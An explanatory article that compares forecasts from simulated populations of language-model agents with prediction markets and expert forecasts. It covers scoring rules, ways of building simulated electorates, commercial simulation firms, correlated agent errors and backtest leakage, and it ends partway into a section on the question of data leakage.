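# Forecasting Markets and Policy with Simulated Populations of AI Agents, Compared with Prediction Markets and Expert Forecasts

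## Three ways to forecast and how forecasts are scored

A simulated population is a large set of artificial people whose answers or actions a computer program generates. Researchers and companies now build these populations with language models such as GPT or Claude, which are AI systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. They have the model play thousands of voters, shoppers or traders and use the combined result to forecast what real people will do. Older methods for the same sort of question include prediction markets, expert forecasts and statistical models of opinion polls, and these have track records.

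One question is enough to show how the methods differ: will a given party win a given Senate seat in November?

A researcher who simulates the voters starts with a description of the state's electorate. The researcher then tells a language model to answer as a particular person, such as a churchgoing 52-year-old woman who leans Republican and follows politics closely. The description of that person is a persona, and a language model answering as one persona is a simulated respondent. The researcher asks several thousand simulated respondents the ballot question and counts their answers to get a vote share, perhaps 52% for the party's candidate.

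A prediction market produces forecasts through the prices at which people trade. Sethi's *Prediction Markets* (2023) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if a named candidate wins and nothing otherwise. When it trades at 9 cents, the buyer puts up 9 cents and the seller puts up the other 91. An observer can read that price as a 9% chance that the candidate will win. If the price later rises to 15 cents, the buyer can sell at a profit without waiting for the result, so anyone with new information has a reason to trade on it immediately. The price only approximates a probability, because it reflects traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs.

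The remaining approach is to ask skilled forecasters. Each reads whatever they choose and states a probability, such as 65%. A prediction poll combines many of these probabilities statistically. Some polls use superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

Two other methods serve as baselines. A poll-based model uses statistics to turn polls and other indicators into a probability of winning. A direct model forecast is the probability a language model gives when asked the Senate question without simulating any people. If the direct forecast scores as well as the simulation, then simulating thousands of personas added computation without improving the forecast.

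### From the People Machine to simulated respondents

Simulated electorates date back more than sixty years. Ed Greenfield, an advertising man, founded the Simulmatics Corporation in New York in 1959, and Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led its research. Pool's team gathered punch cards from more than sixty polls, covering over 100,000 interviews, according to The Living Library. In an article excerpted by Bunk, the historian Jill Lepore writes that the team then sorted voters into 480 types and issues into 52 clusters, and built a simulation of the 1960 presidential election to test scenarios. One voter type was "Eastern, metropolitan, lower-income, white, Catholic, female Democrat". Greenfield called the program the People Machine.

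The Democrats mainly wanted to know whether John F. Kennedy should play down his Catholicism or confront the issue. According to the company's report, quoted in Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018), Kennedy had already "lost the bulk of the votes he would lose" if anti-Catholicism embittered the campaign. On that reading, confronting the issue would lose him few more votes. This is a conditional forecast, a statement of what would happen if the candidate did something. People who simulate policies still make such forecasts, which are hard to check because only one of the alternatives ever takes place.

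The simulation also produced figures for individual states, which could be tested. Pool and Robert Abelson had described the method in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961), and Pool gave a book-length account in *Candidates, issues, and strategies* (1964). *Election Simulation* (1965), an article in a European sociology journal, discussed the simulation's fit across the states using correlations and root-mean-square error, a measure still in use. It also noted that the equation for Protestant Republicans was biased towards Nixon because it used 1956, the year of Eisenhower's landslide, as its base. The article listed other early efforts, including a German simulation of how different electoral systems might work. It is still not entirely clear how well the People Machine worked, according to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*. Lepore regards most of its results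 as common sense. The company folded in 1970.

The People Machine's 480 voter types were not quite an agent-based model in the current sense. In an agent-based model, a researcher writes rules for many separate agents, runs them forward step by step, and watches what the group does. The agents usually affect one another, as when a driver brakes because the car in front has braked. Both approaches are limited because somebody has to write down in advance how each agent responds to each possible event. Somebody also has to choose how finely to divide the population. *SimPolitics* (McKelvey, 2026), a history of American attempts to solve politics with computers, treats the tension between fine detail and large scale as a recurring problem in such systems.

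Language models removed the need to write the rules. A language model is a probability distribution over the next word or word fragment, given all the text so far: $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", which is more likely to be followed by "home" than by "bananas". Changing "come" to "eat" reverses the order. A persona is text placed before the question, and it shifts the probabilities of the possible answers in the same way.

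Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in three waves of the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of voters. The backstories included details such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. The researchers then had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, complete a sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for". They called the result a silicon sample, and its overall vote shares came within a few percentage points of those the participants had reported.

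*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes four attempts to rerun human experiments with simulated participants, each identified only by a title and a surname. In the first three, larger models simulated people more faithfully than smaller ones.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) applied the idea to economics in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They use the term *Homo silicus* for a language model that a researcher gives preferences, information and a budget, then places in a scenario. In one scenario, taken from a 1980s survey, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the human respondents thought this unfair. Horton and colleagues gave the scenario to GPT-4 under six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and varied the new price from $16 to $100. The simulated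 respondents generally rated larger increases as less fair, and those on the right objected less. In about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 answers were identical, whereas real people's answers would vary. Because GPT-4's training data might have included the original study, they repeated the exercise in ten other languages and with different goods and events.

Horton and colleagues compare this approach to economic theory, as a cheap way to find out which experiments are worth running, and say that its results still need to be confirmed with data from real people. Forecasting is harder because the forecaster must commit to a number before the outcome is known, and anyone can then measure the error.

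### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives the party a 70% chance and the party loses, the forecaster has not necessarily made a mistake, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Judging a forecaster takes a series of forecasts and a rule that turns the series into a number. The usual rule comes from the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing systems tempted meteorologists to forecast whatever would score well instead of what they expected, and proposed a score that would remove the temptation. In the form that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives for events that either happen or do not, it is

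$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_t$ is the probability stated for event $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower scores are better and zero is perfect.

Suppose a forecaster gives the party's chances in five Senate races.

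| Race | Stated probability | Party won? | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes (1) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.70 | Yes (1) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.60 | No (0) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.30 | No (0) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.10 | No (0) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.56, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.112. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Most of the forecaster's score comes from race 3, where they mildly favored the wrong outcome. A confident miss would have raised the score far more. If the party had won race 5, that squared gap would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the score would have been 0.272, worse than saying 50% every time.

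This steep price for misplaced confidence is what makes honesty the best policy. Take a forecaster who believes the party has a 70% chance. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Rounding up to a bold 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes $q$ and states $p$ can expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest when $p = q$. A forecaster who hopes to beat the system by stating only zeros and ones, Brier wrote, "is fooling nobody but himself".

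Brier's own formula differs from Siegert's in one respect, which makes published results harder to compare. Brier added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so a rain forecast counted once for "rain" and once for "no rain". With two outcomes the two gaps are always the same size, so Brier's total is exactly double Siegert's and runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Brier's scale extends naturally to a race with three or more candidates. But forecasting 50% every time scores 0.50 on Brier's scale and 0.25 on Siegert's. A published score of 0.30 could therefore belong to a respectable forecaster if it is on Brier's scale (0.15 on Siegert's), or to one who would have done better to say 50% every time if it is on Siegert's.

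A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In Brier's example, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the longer scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who knew only that frequency and said 30% each time would have scored 0.42. The comparison is fair because both scores cover the same ten occasions. Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared this way, because some sets are easier than others.

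Sethi's comparison of a model with a market meets that condition. It uses daily probabilities from *The Economist*'s election model and daily prices on PredictIt, a real-money exchange, for 13 battleground states over the 216 days before the 2020 American election. On the shorter scale, the model scored 0.1523 and the market 0.1539, nearly a tie. A plain average of the two forecasts scored 0.1499, better than either, because they erred in different states. The model gave the losing candidate a high probability in Florida and North Carolina, while the market's prices for Minnesota and New Hampshire were too close to even.

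Those scores rest on 2,808 pairs of forecasts but only thirteen outcomes, all from one election. Sethi shows how much a few of those outcomes matter by simulating a trader that starts with $1,000 in each state and bets as if the model's probabilities were true. The trader finished about 16% up, but it would have finished about 7% down if the three closest states (Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin) had gone the other way.

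### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score mixes two different virtues. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. The other is resolution, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Murphy separated them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and the split is now standard in weather forecasting. To apply it, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Write $P_k$ for the probability stated in group $k$, $n_k$ for the number of forecasts in the group, $f_k$ for the fraction of them where the event happened, and $\bar{o}$ for the fraction of all $N$ events that happened. Then

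$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events, peaking at 0.25 when half of them happen and falling towards zero when nearly all or nearly none do. A low Brier score on a set of lopsided races therefore takes little skill.

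Suppose a party wins 50 of 100 Senate races. Forecaster A gives the party a 50% chance in every race. Forecaster B gives it a 90% chance in 50 races, of which it wins 45, and a 10% chance in the other 50, of which it wins 5. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help a donor decide where to send money. Forecaster C divides the races as B does but is underconfident, saying 70% where B says 90% and 30% where B says 10%.

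| Forecaster | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C: 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

C is the worst calibrated of the three but still a far better forecaster than A. C's fault is also easier to correct than A's. Anyone with C's past record can see that events C gave a 70% chance have happened 90% of the time, and can adjust future forecasts to match. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot add resolution. Nobody could work out which seats the party will win by adjusting A's forecasts in this way. Brier made much the same point in 1950, when he warned that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not by itself show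 that forecasts are useful.

Showing that a method is "well calibrated" therefore establishes less than it may appear to, and it takes many forecasts. In the five-race example, every stated probability is different, so each group contains a single race and its observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. Murphy's formula then gives a reliability of 0.112, equal to the whole Brier score, and the highest possible resolution. We can't learn anything about the forecaster from either figure. Siegert notes that this problem arises whenever there are nearly as many groups as forecasts. The usual remedy is to pool neighbouring probabilities, such as everything from 60% to 70%, but five forecasts are too few for pooling to help much. Elections for high office are rare, which limits what anyone can show about calibration on them.

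### Scoring a vote share

A simulated electorate puts out a share of the vote, and a share calls for a different measure. Root-mean-square error takes the gap between the forecast share and the true share in each contest, squares it, averages the squares, and takes the square root to get back to percentage points:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2}$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the forecast share in contest $i$ and $s_i$ the true one. The silicon samples of Argyle and colleagues make a convenient example. For 2012 they gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote, against 40.4% among the human participants. For 2016 they gave Donald Trump 43.2%, against 47.7%, and for 2020 they gave Trump 47.2%, against 41.2%. The errors are −1.3, −4.5 and +6.0 points. Their squares average 19.3, so the root-mean-square error is 4.4 points. The plain average of the errors, ignoring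 signs, is 3.9; squaring gives the large miss in 2020 more weight. That year is the one that most resembles a forecast, since GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The target in all three years was what survey participants said they had done, which is not the same thing as the election result.

Vote shares and margins are easy to confuse. In a two-party race, the margin is the winner's share minus the loser's, so any error in the share is doubled in the margin. For example, a 4.4-point error in the share is an 8.8-point error in the margin.

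Root-mean-square error measures how close a simulation came to the result, not how well calibrated it is. Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen, so a simulation that produces only a vote share cannot be scored for it. The 52% from the simulated Senate electorate is a vote share, not a 52% chance of winning. The chance it implies depends on how far such simulations usually miss. If their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a typical size of 1 point, a forecast share of 52% means about a 98% chance of winning. If the typical error is 2 points, the chance is about 84%, and at 4.4 points it is roughly two in three.

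The random variation within a simulation can understate the error in its predicted vote share. With 10,000 simulated respondents, that variation is only about half a percentage point, which makes a 52% share look like a near-certain win. But it excludes any bias the respondents share because the same language model produced them all, and adding more respondents doesn't reduce that bias. Simply calling the race for whoever is ahead amounts to forecasting a 100% chance of winning, so a single wrong call gets the worst possible score, 1.

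A researcher can do better by publishing a probability distribution over possible vote shares along with the central figure. The continuous ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score that Siegert also covers, compares that distribution with the share the candidate won. If the forecast is a single figure, the score equals the absolute error in percentage points.

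## How a simulated population is built and turned into a forecast

A researcher building a simulated electorate first has to decide whom to include, how to describe them, what to tell them about current events and how to interpret their replies. Any of these decisions can shift the predicted vote share by several percentage points.

### From a population frame to a vote share

Building a simulated population starts with a population frame, which defines who belongs to the population and in what proportions. For a Senate race, the frame should cover the people who will vote, who are harder to identify than the state's residents. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that handles the whole process. A researcher enters targets, such as the share of each age group and education level, from a census, a survey or personal knowledge. The program then draws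 profiles from five pools. Two hold about 10.1 million profiles of real users of X and of RedNote, a Chinese social network, and the other three hold synthetic characters.

People who post on social media don't resemble the electorate, so the program reweights them by iterative proportional fitting. It adjusts their weights to match the electorate's age totals, then its education totals. The second adjustment shifts the age totals slightly, so the program repeats both steps until both sets of totals match. In the invented example below, 60% of the pool is under 50 and 60% has a degree, compared with 50% and 40% of the electorate.

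| Group | Share of pool | Share after fitting | Support for the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 40% | 24.1% | 60% |
| Under 50, no degree | 20% | 25.9% | 50% |
| 50 or over, degree | 20% | 15.9% | 50% |
| 50 or over, no degree | 20% | 34.1% | 40% |

The party gets 52% of the vote if every answer counts equally and 49% under the fitted weights, so the weighting alone changes the forecast winner.

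Fitting corrects the totals but keeps the pool's links between traits. In the example, the odds of having a degree are twice as high for the under-50s, both before and after fitting. If that link exists only among people who post on X, fitting does not remove it. Aaru's *How a simulation works*, a guide from a company that sells simulations, warns that a population can match every separate total and still put retirees in classrooms. One of SocioVerse2's synthetic pools has this weakness because it was matched only to the totals for single traits. SocioVerse2 states that this pool represents no real population.

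Each profile then becomes a persona, which in SocioVerse2 combines demographic labels, a description in ordinary language and a starting state, such as an initial opinion. When no pool records a trait the study needs, the program generates a plausible value from the person's other traits and labels it synthetic.

More detail does not reliably make a persona more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two openly available models on more than 70,000 answers from the American part of the World Values Survey. Giving the models personas with several attributes did not clearly improve the overall match with respondents' real answers, and in many cases made it worse. The personas barely changed the results for most questions but greatly distorted them for a few questions and some underrepresented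 groups.

A language model's training text ends at a certain date, so the researcher also has to supply information about later events. SocioVerse2 draws on 21 sources, including economic statistics, newspaper articles and search trends, and for each simulated month it retrieves only what was public at the time. This keeps later news out of the prompt, but it can't remove anything the model learned in training. SocioVerse2 can also vary the news by simulated person. In its simulation of consumer confidence, homeowners receive mortgage rates and shareholders receive stock-market movements.

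Real answers from the same survey can help more than general news. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rates a simulator by the size of the random sample of real people that would have the same average squared error. On questions from weekly American polls, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 matched a sample of 31 people when it saw no real answers. It matched a sample of 39 when its prompt included the results of three other questions from the same poll, and about 50 when its prompt included half the poll's results. Recent results from other pollsters barely helped. The method is therefore better suited to people who are already running a survey than to people who hope to avoid one.

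The researcher then collects answers, most simply by having the model write one reply per persona. But if the model, answering as one voter, has a 60% chance of naming the party's candidate, a single reply shows only whether it named the candidate, which loses the 60% and adds random noise. With some models, the researcher can instead read the probabilities of the possible next words and average them over all the personas. SocioVerse2's consumer-confidence simulation uses a related method, in which GPT-4o assigns a probability to every possible survey answer for each household.

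Researchers can also skip simulating individuals by describing the population to the model and asking what percentage would choose each option. *Out of One, Many* made simulated individuals popular, but later research gives some support to asking for percentages directly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models are better at describing a group's opinions than at role-playing its members, and that simulated samples vary less than real ones. Bang and colleagues found that a panel of sixteen personas did not consistently beat a direct request for percentages.

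Finally, the program applies the weights and adds up the answers. Some designs make further adjustments. In the consumer-confidence simulation, 5,000 households answer the questions, and a statistical model extends their answers to a population of 250,000. The program then blends each month's result with the previous month's official figure. Because confidence usually changes little from month to month, some of the final forecast's accuracy comes from that earlier figure rather than from the simulated households.

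### Independent respondents, digital twins and interacting agents

Most simulations follow one of three designs, which differ in what an agent stands for and in whether agents can influence one another.

| Design | What each agent stands for | What the builder needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent simulated respondents | A kind of person | Population totals and a language model | Nobody can persuade or copy anyone else |
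| Digital twins | One particular real person | Interviews with that person, or their past answers | Detailed personal data are slow to collect |
| Interacting simulation | A member of a group or network | Personas, plus rules for who sees what and when | Many model calls, and errors can spread |

The silicon samples in *Out of One, Many* consist of independent simulated respondents. Each reply depends only on its own prompt, so a computer can collect thousands at once. This method suits questions about settled opinions better than questions about a rumor or a late swing, where people react to what others are doing.

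A digital twin is an agent built from a record of a real person instead of a generic description. One research team interviewed 1,000 people and built an agent from each interview. Others use people's earlier survey answers. Twins based on a representative sample keep its real combinations of traits, so researchers don't have to reconstruct them from census totals. Researchers can also ask a twin and the real person a new question and compare their answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) argues for this stricter test because a total can be correct even when individual answers are wrong. If one twin wrongly says yes and another wrongly says no, the errors cancel out in the total, but a campaign that used those twins to decide whom to contact would pick the wrong people.

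An interacting simulation runs in rounds. SocioVerse2 simulates Chicago with 19,235 weighted households in 781 census tracts. At the start of each round, the program updates the city, for example by adding two transit stations to a tract. It then shows each household the information that would reach it, such as citywide news or a notice for its ward. Each household decides whether to stay or move and gives a reason, for example that a tract is safe enough to make up for having few neighbors of the household's own group. The program carries out the moves, recalculates each tract's population and saves the decisions, which become part of the households' memories for the next round.

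Fifteen rounds took about 275,000 calls to a language model. The program made one call for each type of household in each tract, far fewer than one for every household would have required. In a separate study of opinion on social media, Zhang and colleagues used language models only for a core of influential users and simple rules for everyone else.

Researchers can also use saved decisions to simulate what would have happened under other conditions. SocioVerse2 can replay the first four rounds of an opinion simulation exactly in two copies, add a media campaign to one of them in the fifth round, and let both continue. The difference between the copies is the campaign's effect inside the simulation. Zhang and colleagues call such experiments the most valuable use of their platform, but say they are difficult to validate, as other conditional forecasts are.

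*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator of X and Reddit that supports up to a million agents. Separate components keep track of the simulated platform, recommend posts to each agent and control the passage of time. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the simulator reaches this size partly because only some agents are active at any moment and some of their actions need no language model. Its agents spread misinformation, polarize and follow the herd. These patterns resemble those on real social media, but reproducing them is much easier than forecasting when they will occur or how strong they will be.

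MiroFish, advertised as a tool for "Predicting Anything", uses OASIS's engine for forecasting. A user uploads a text, such as a news report or a draft policy, and types a question. The program extracts the people and organizations in the text, maps the relationships between them, writes personas, and runs the agents on two simulated platforms at once. Another agent then writes a report, and the user can question any of the participants. The program has no population frame, since its agents come from whatever the uploaded text mentions. Because the forecast is a written report, someone must extract a probability or a quantity from it before it can be scored.

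MiroFish's developers speak of thousands of agents, but a trial by the advertising group WPP used about 25. The tester wanted 100, but the program sets the number from the names in the input text, according to WPP's *MiroFish*. The trial asked whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher or lower that day. After several technical failures, it produced a clean result for one trading day, May 14, 2026. MiroFish and a single call to Google's Gemini with the same text both predicted a fall, but the index rose 0.77%. One day is too little data to rank the two methods, but repeating the comparison over several hundred days could provide enough.

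Making individual agents more realistic does not guarantee a better forecast for the group. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) analyzed 9,455 recorded runs in which 32 language-model agents repeatedly updated a yes-or-no opinion. Itkin trained small statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion, then ran the models forward on their own predictions. Including the neighbors' opinions improved individual predictions in all 16 settings, but it improved forecasts of the whole group less consistently, depending on which questions and networks were new. Group forecasts are difficult partly because a small error in one round becomes an input to the next. Itkin predicted artificial agents rather than people, but a simulation of people also feeds its own errors into later rounds.

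### What Simile and Aaru sell

Simile and Aaru have turned these methods into businesses. According to Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), a Chinese account of the industry, Simile uses long interviews to reproduce how particular people remember and decide, while Aaru assembles populations more quickly from public and licensed data.

Simile, based in Palo Alto, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. CVS Health, an American pharmacy chain, used 400,000 of Simile's AI twins of real consumers to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims 85–99% accuracy, but that figure means little without a baseline.

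Aaru says that it combines public statistics with anonymized purchases, records of the places people visit, search data and media use. It learns from these which traits go together, then samples complete profiles. Aaru says it trains the system to fit both individual responses and population totals, so that it can't match the totals with implausible people. Its example of a supermarket study uses three groups of 10,000 agents each. Eva Roytburg (2026) reports in *21-year-old AI startup cofounder's sales pitch to clients* that Aaru raised money in December 2025 at a headline valuation of $1 billion, though some investors paid a lower price. Its annual recurring revenue was then below $10 million. Clients include McDonald's, Accenture and Bayer, and Aaru's *Working toward a more certain future* lists choosing political candidates and trading futures among its uses.

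Speed is one of the companies' selling points. The consulting firm EY spent six months surveying 3,600 wealthy investors for a study of global wealth. Aaru says it recreated the study in a day, without seeing the results, and reached a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the real answers. A rank correlation measures only how closely the order of the options matches. If real investors split 50%, 30% and 20% among three options and simulated investors split 40%, 35% and 25%, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the leading option is off by ten points.

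Aaru also argues that surveys are a poor standard, because people misreport what they do. Its co-founder Ned Koh told a conference that 82% of EY's respondents expected to keep their parents' wealth manager, but only 20% to 30% of heirs do. The simulation's figure was about 40%, Roytburg reports. By Koh's numbers, the simulation was much closer than the survey but still 10 to 20 points too high. The example also shows why Aaru needs records of actual behavior, since a simulation that matched the survey perfectly would have reproduced its error.

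Both companies say simulation is cheaper than fieldwork, and agents that answer independently do need little more than computing time. But Huxiu reports that costs rise as interactions between agents grow more complex, and it lists cost and the lack of common standards for accuracy among the industry's main obstacles.

The companies' most distinctive argument is that they can simulate conditions that do not exist yet. Simile's *Announcing our $100M Series A* invites customers to "Run counterfactuals you can’t run in real life". Aaru offers to estimate how demand would change in a recession, or what would happen if a competitor cut its prices. Prediction markets rarely cover such questions because they need an outcome that everyone can check and enough traders who care about it. A supermarket that wants to know at what price shoppers would stop trying its own-brand cereal has neither. Without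 a market, there is no market price to compare the simulation with.

### Why more agents do not mean more certainty

Companies often mention how many agents they run, and a large number sounds like a large survey sample. Whether it works like one depends on whether the agents' errors are independent. Suppose that each agent's answer misses the truth by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two agents have correlation $r$. The sum of $n$ errors then has $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

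$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

With independent errors, this would be $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated crowd is therefore only as accurate as a smaller, independent one of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 1,000 agents with $r = 0.05$, the denominator is 50.95 and the effective number is about 20. That correlation can arise if just 5% of the variance in each agent's error comes from a source all the agents share.

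| Agents | Worth if $r$ = 0.001 | Worth if $r$ = 0.01 | Worth if $r$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 990 | 100 | 20 |

The effective number of agents never exceeds $1/r$, however many the researcher adds. SocioVerse2's consumer-confidence simulation also stopped improving as it grew, although its design doesn't isolate the role of correlated errors. Zhang and colleagues kept the same 5,000 core households and varied how far they extended the population. The average error fell from 6.10 index points at 25,000 households to 1.72 at 250,000, but only to 1.70 at 500,000.

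Several things can bias all the agents in the same direction. An outdated news summary misinforms every agent that reads it. Agents that read one another's posts may copy one another's mistakes. Most simulations also run every agent on the same language model, so a bias in that model can affect them all.

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) measured how much the underlying model matters compared with the persona. The researchers ran 214 simulations of small social networks in which several models controlled the agents. They took the personas from accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and ran the same persona on different models in different simulations. They then counted the comments that each agent's posts attracted.

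When two models shared a network, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the choice of model explained 31.7% and the persona 5.6%. In the four-model networks, the model still explained 32% of the variation in data held back from the fitting, but predicting from the persona was worse than using no information. The networks also grew from 20 to 40 agents as the researchers added models, so the number of models may not be the only reason for the change. In matched comparisons, a persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ran it and 8.9 when Mistral's Magistral-Small did.

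The experiment concerned popularity among artificial agents and did not test any forecasts, but it gives a reason to doubt that a thousand different personas have as many different points of view. In a simulation that uses a single model, the model's influence becomes part of the error the agents share, so it does not show up as differences between them.

Bang and colleagues found that mixing several models helps little because different models make mostly the same mistakes. They asked sixteen models from six developers to estimate the answers to 961 survey questions. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the whole set would have been worth 207 real respondents. Instead, it was worth 25, while the best model alone was worth 23. On 250 questions from polls conducted after every model's training had ended, all sixteen together were worth 50 respondents and the best one was worth 49.

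The formula for correlated agents explains why. GPT and Claude models of similar strength had error correlations between 0.68 and 0.81, and at 0.8, sixteen equally good models provide only 1.2 times as much information as one. Because their errors are correlated, agreement between models is also weak evidence that a forecast is right. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best model missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

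A single real answer can reveal the size of an error that a simulation's estimates share, which makes it possible to correct them. Suppose a simulation puts support for a policy at 46% overall and 40% among women, and a real poll then finds 52% overall. The simulation's six-point gap may be accurate even though both of its levels are too low, so subtracting the gap from the real figure gives a corrected estimate of 46% for women. If the two errors are equally large and have correlation $\rho$, the correction multiplies the simulation's worth by $1/[2(1-\rho)]$. This factor is 2.5 at a correlation of 0.8, but below 0.5 the correction makes the estimate worse. For demographic and political subgroups, the correction raised the worth of Claude Fable 5.2 from 27 respondents to 116. Putting the overall result in the prompt raised it to 163.

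An election forecaster has no real result to use before the vote. The forecaster can use polls or past elections instead, but part of the forecast's accuracy then comes from that data, so the forecast should be compared with a poll-based model that uses the same data.

### From a simulated lead to a chance of winning

Suppose a simulated electorate gives the party's Senate candidate a 3-point lead, 51.5% to 48.5%. As with a vote share, the chance of winning that this implies depends on how far such leads usually miss. For bell-curve errors centered on zero with standard deviation $s$, it is

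$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{lead}}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

A forecaster who treats the agents as an ordinary random sample calculates $s$ from their number, $n$. In an evenly split race, the standard error of a candidate's share is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, and the standard error of the lead is twice that, $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 agents, the standard error of the lead is 3.2 points. The lead is then 0.95 standard errors, which gives an 83% chance of winning. With 100,000 agents, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and victory looks almost certain.

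Now assume that simulated leads typically miss real results by 8.3 points, slightly less than the 8.8 points implied by the silicon samples in *Out of One, Many*.

| Source of error | Typical error in the lead | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only, 1,000 agents | 3.2 points | 83% |
| Sampling only, 100,000 agents | 0.3 points | Over 99.9% |
| Assumed real-world error | 8.3 points | 64% |

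Adding the sampling error to the real-world error hardly changes the forecast. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total error is 8.9 points with 1,000 agents and 8.3 with 100,000. This hundredfold increase in agents raises the estimated chance of winning from 63% to 64%.

A very small correlation between agents' errors can produce an error of this size. An independent sample of about 145 people would have a typical error of 8.3 points in the lead. By the formula for effective sample size, a correlation of 0.007 is enough to keep any number of agents from being more accurate than that sample.

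Treating sampling error as the total error leads to overconfidence, which the Brier score penalizes. To estimate the total error, a forecaster needs to compare earlier simulated leads with results that the language model could not already have known, because the number of agents is not enough to determine it.

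## How a simulated forecast can be tested fairly

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field up to May 2025 and found only three studies that tested simulations on new data, such as results that nobody had yet collected or published. Researchers usually run a backtest instead, which is a test on events whose outcomes are already known. They pick a past date, give the forecaster only what was available then, and score its answers immediately. A live test, which fixes the forecast before the outcome exists, can take months or years.

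A backtest measures foresight only if no information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. Researchers call it leakage when some does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways this happens. They argue that the impressive scores in earlier work are weak evidence of foresight because leakage could have produced them, though they don't claim to have proved that it did.

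### Telling a model to forget

Text used to train a language model up to the end of 2024 includes the result of that year's American presidential election. If a researcher uses the model to simulate Pennsylvania voters in October 2024, a correct vote total may come from that text instead of the simulation. An obvious precaution is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

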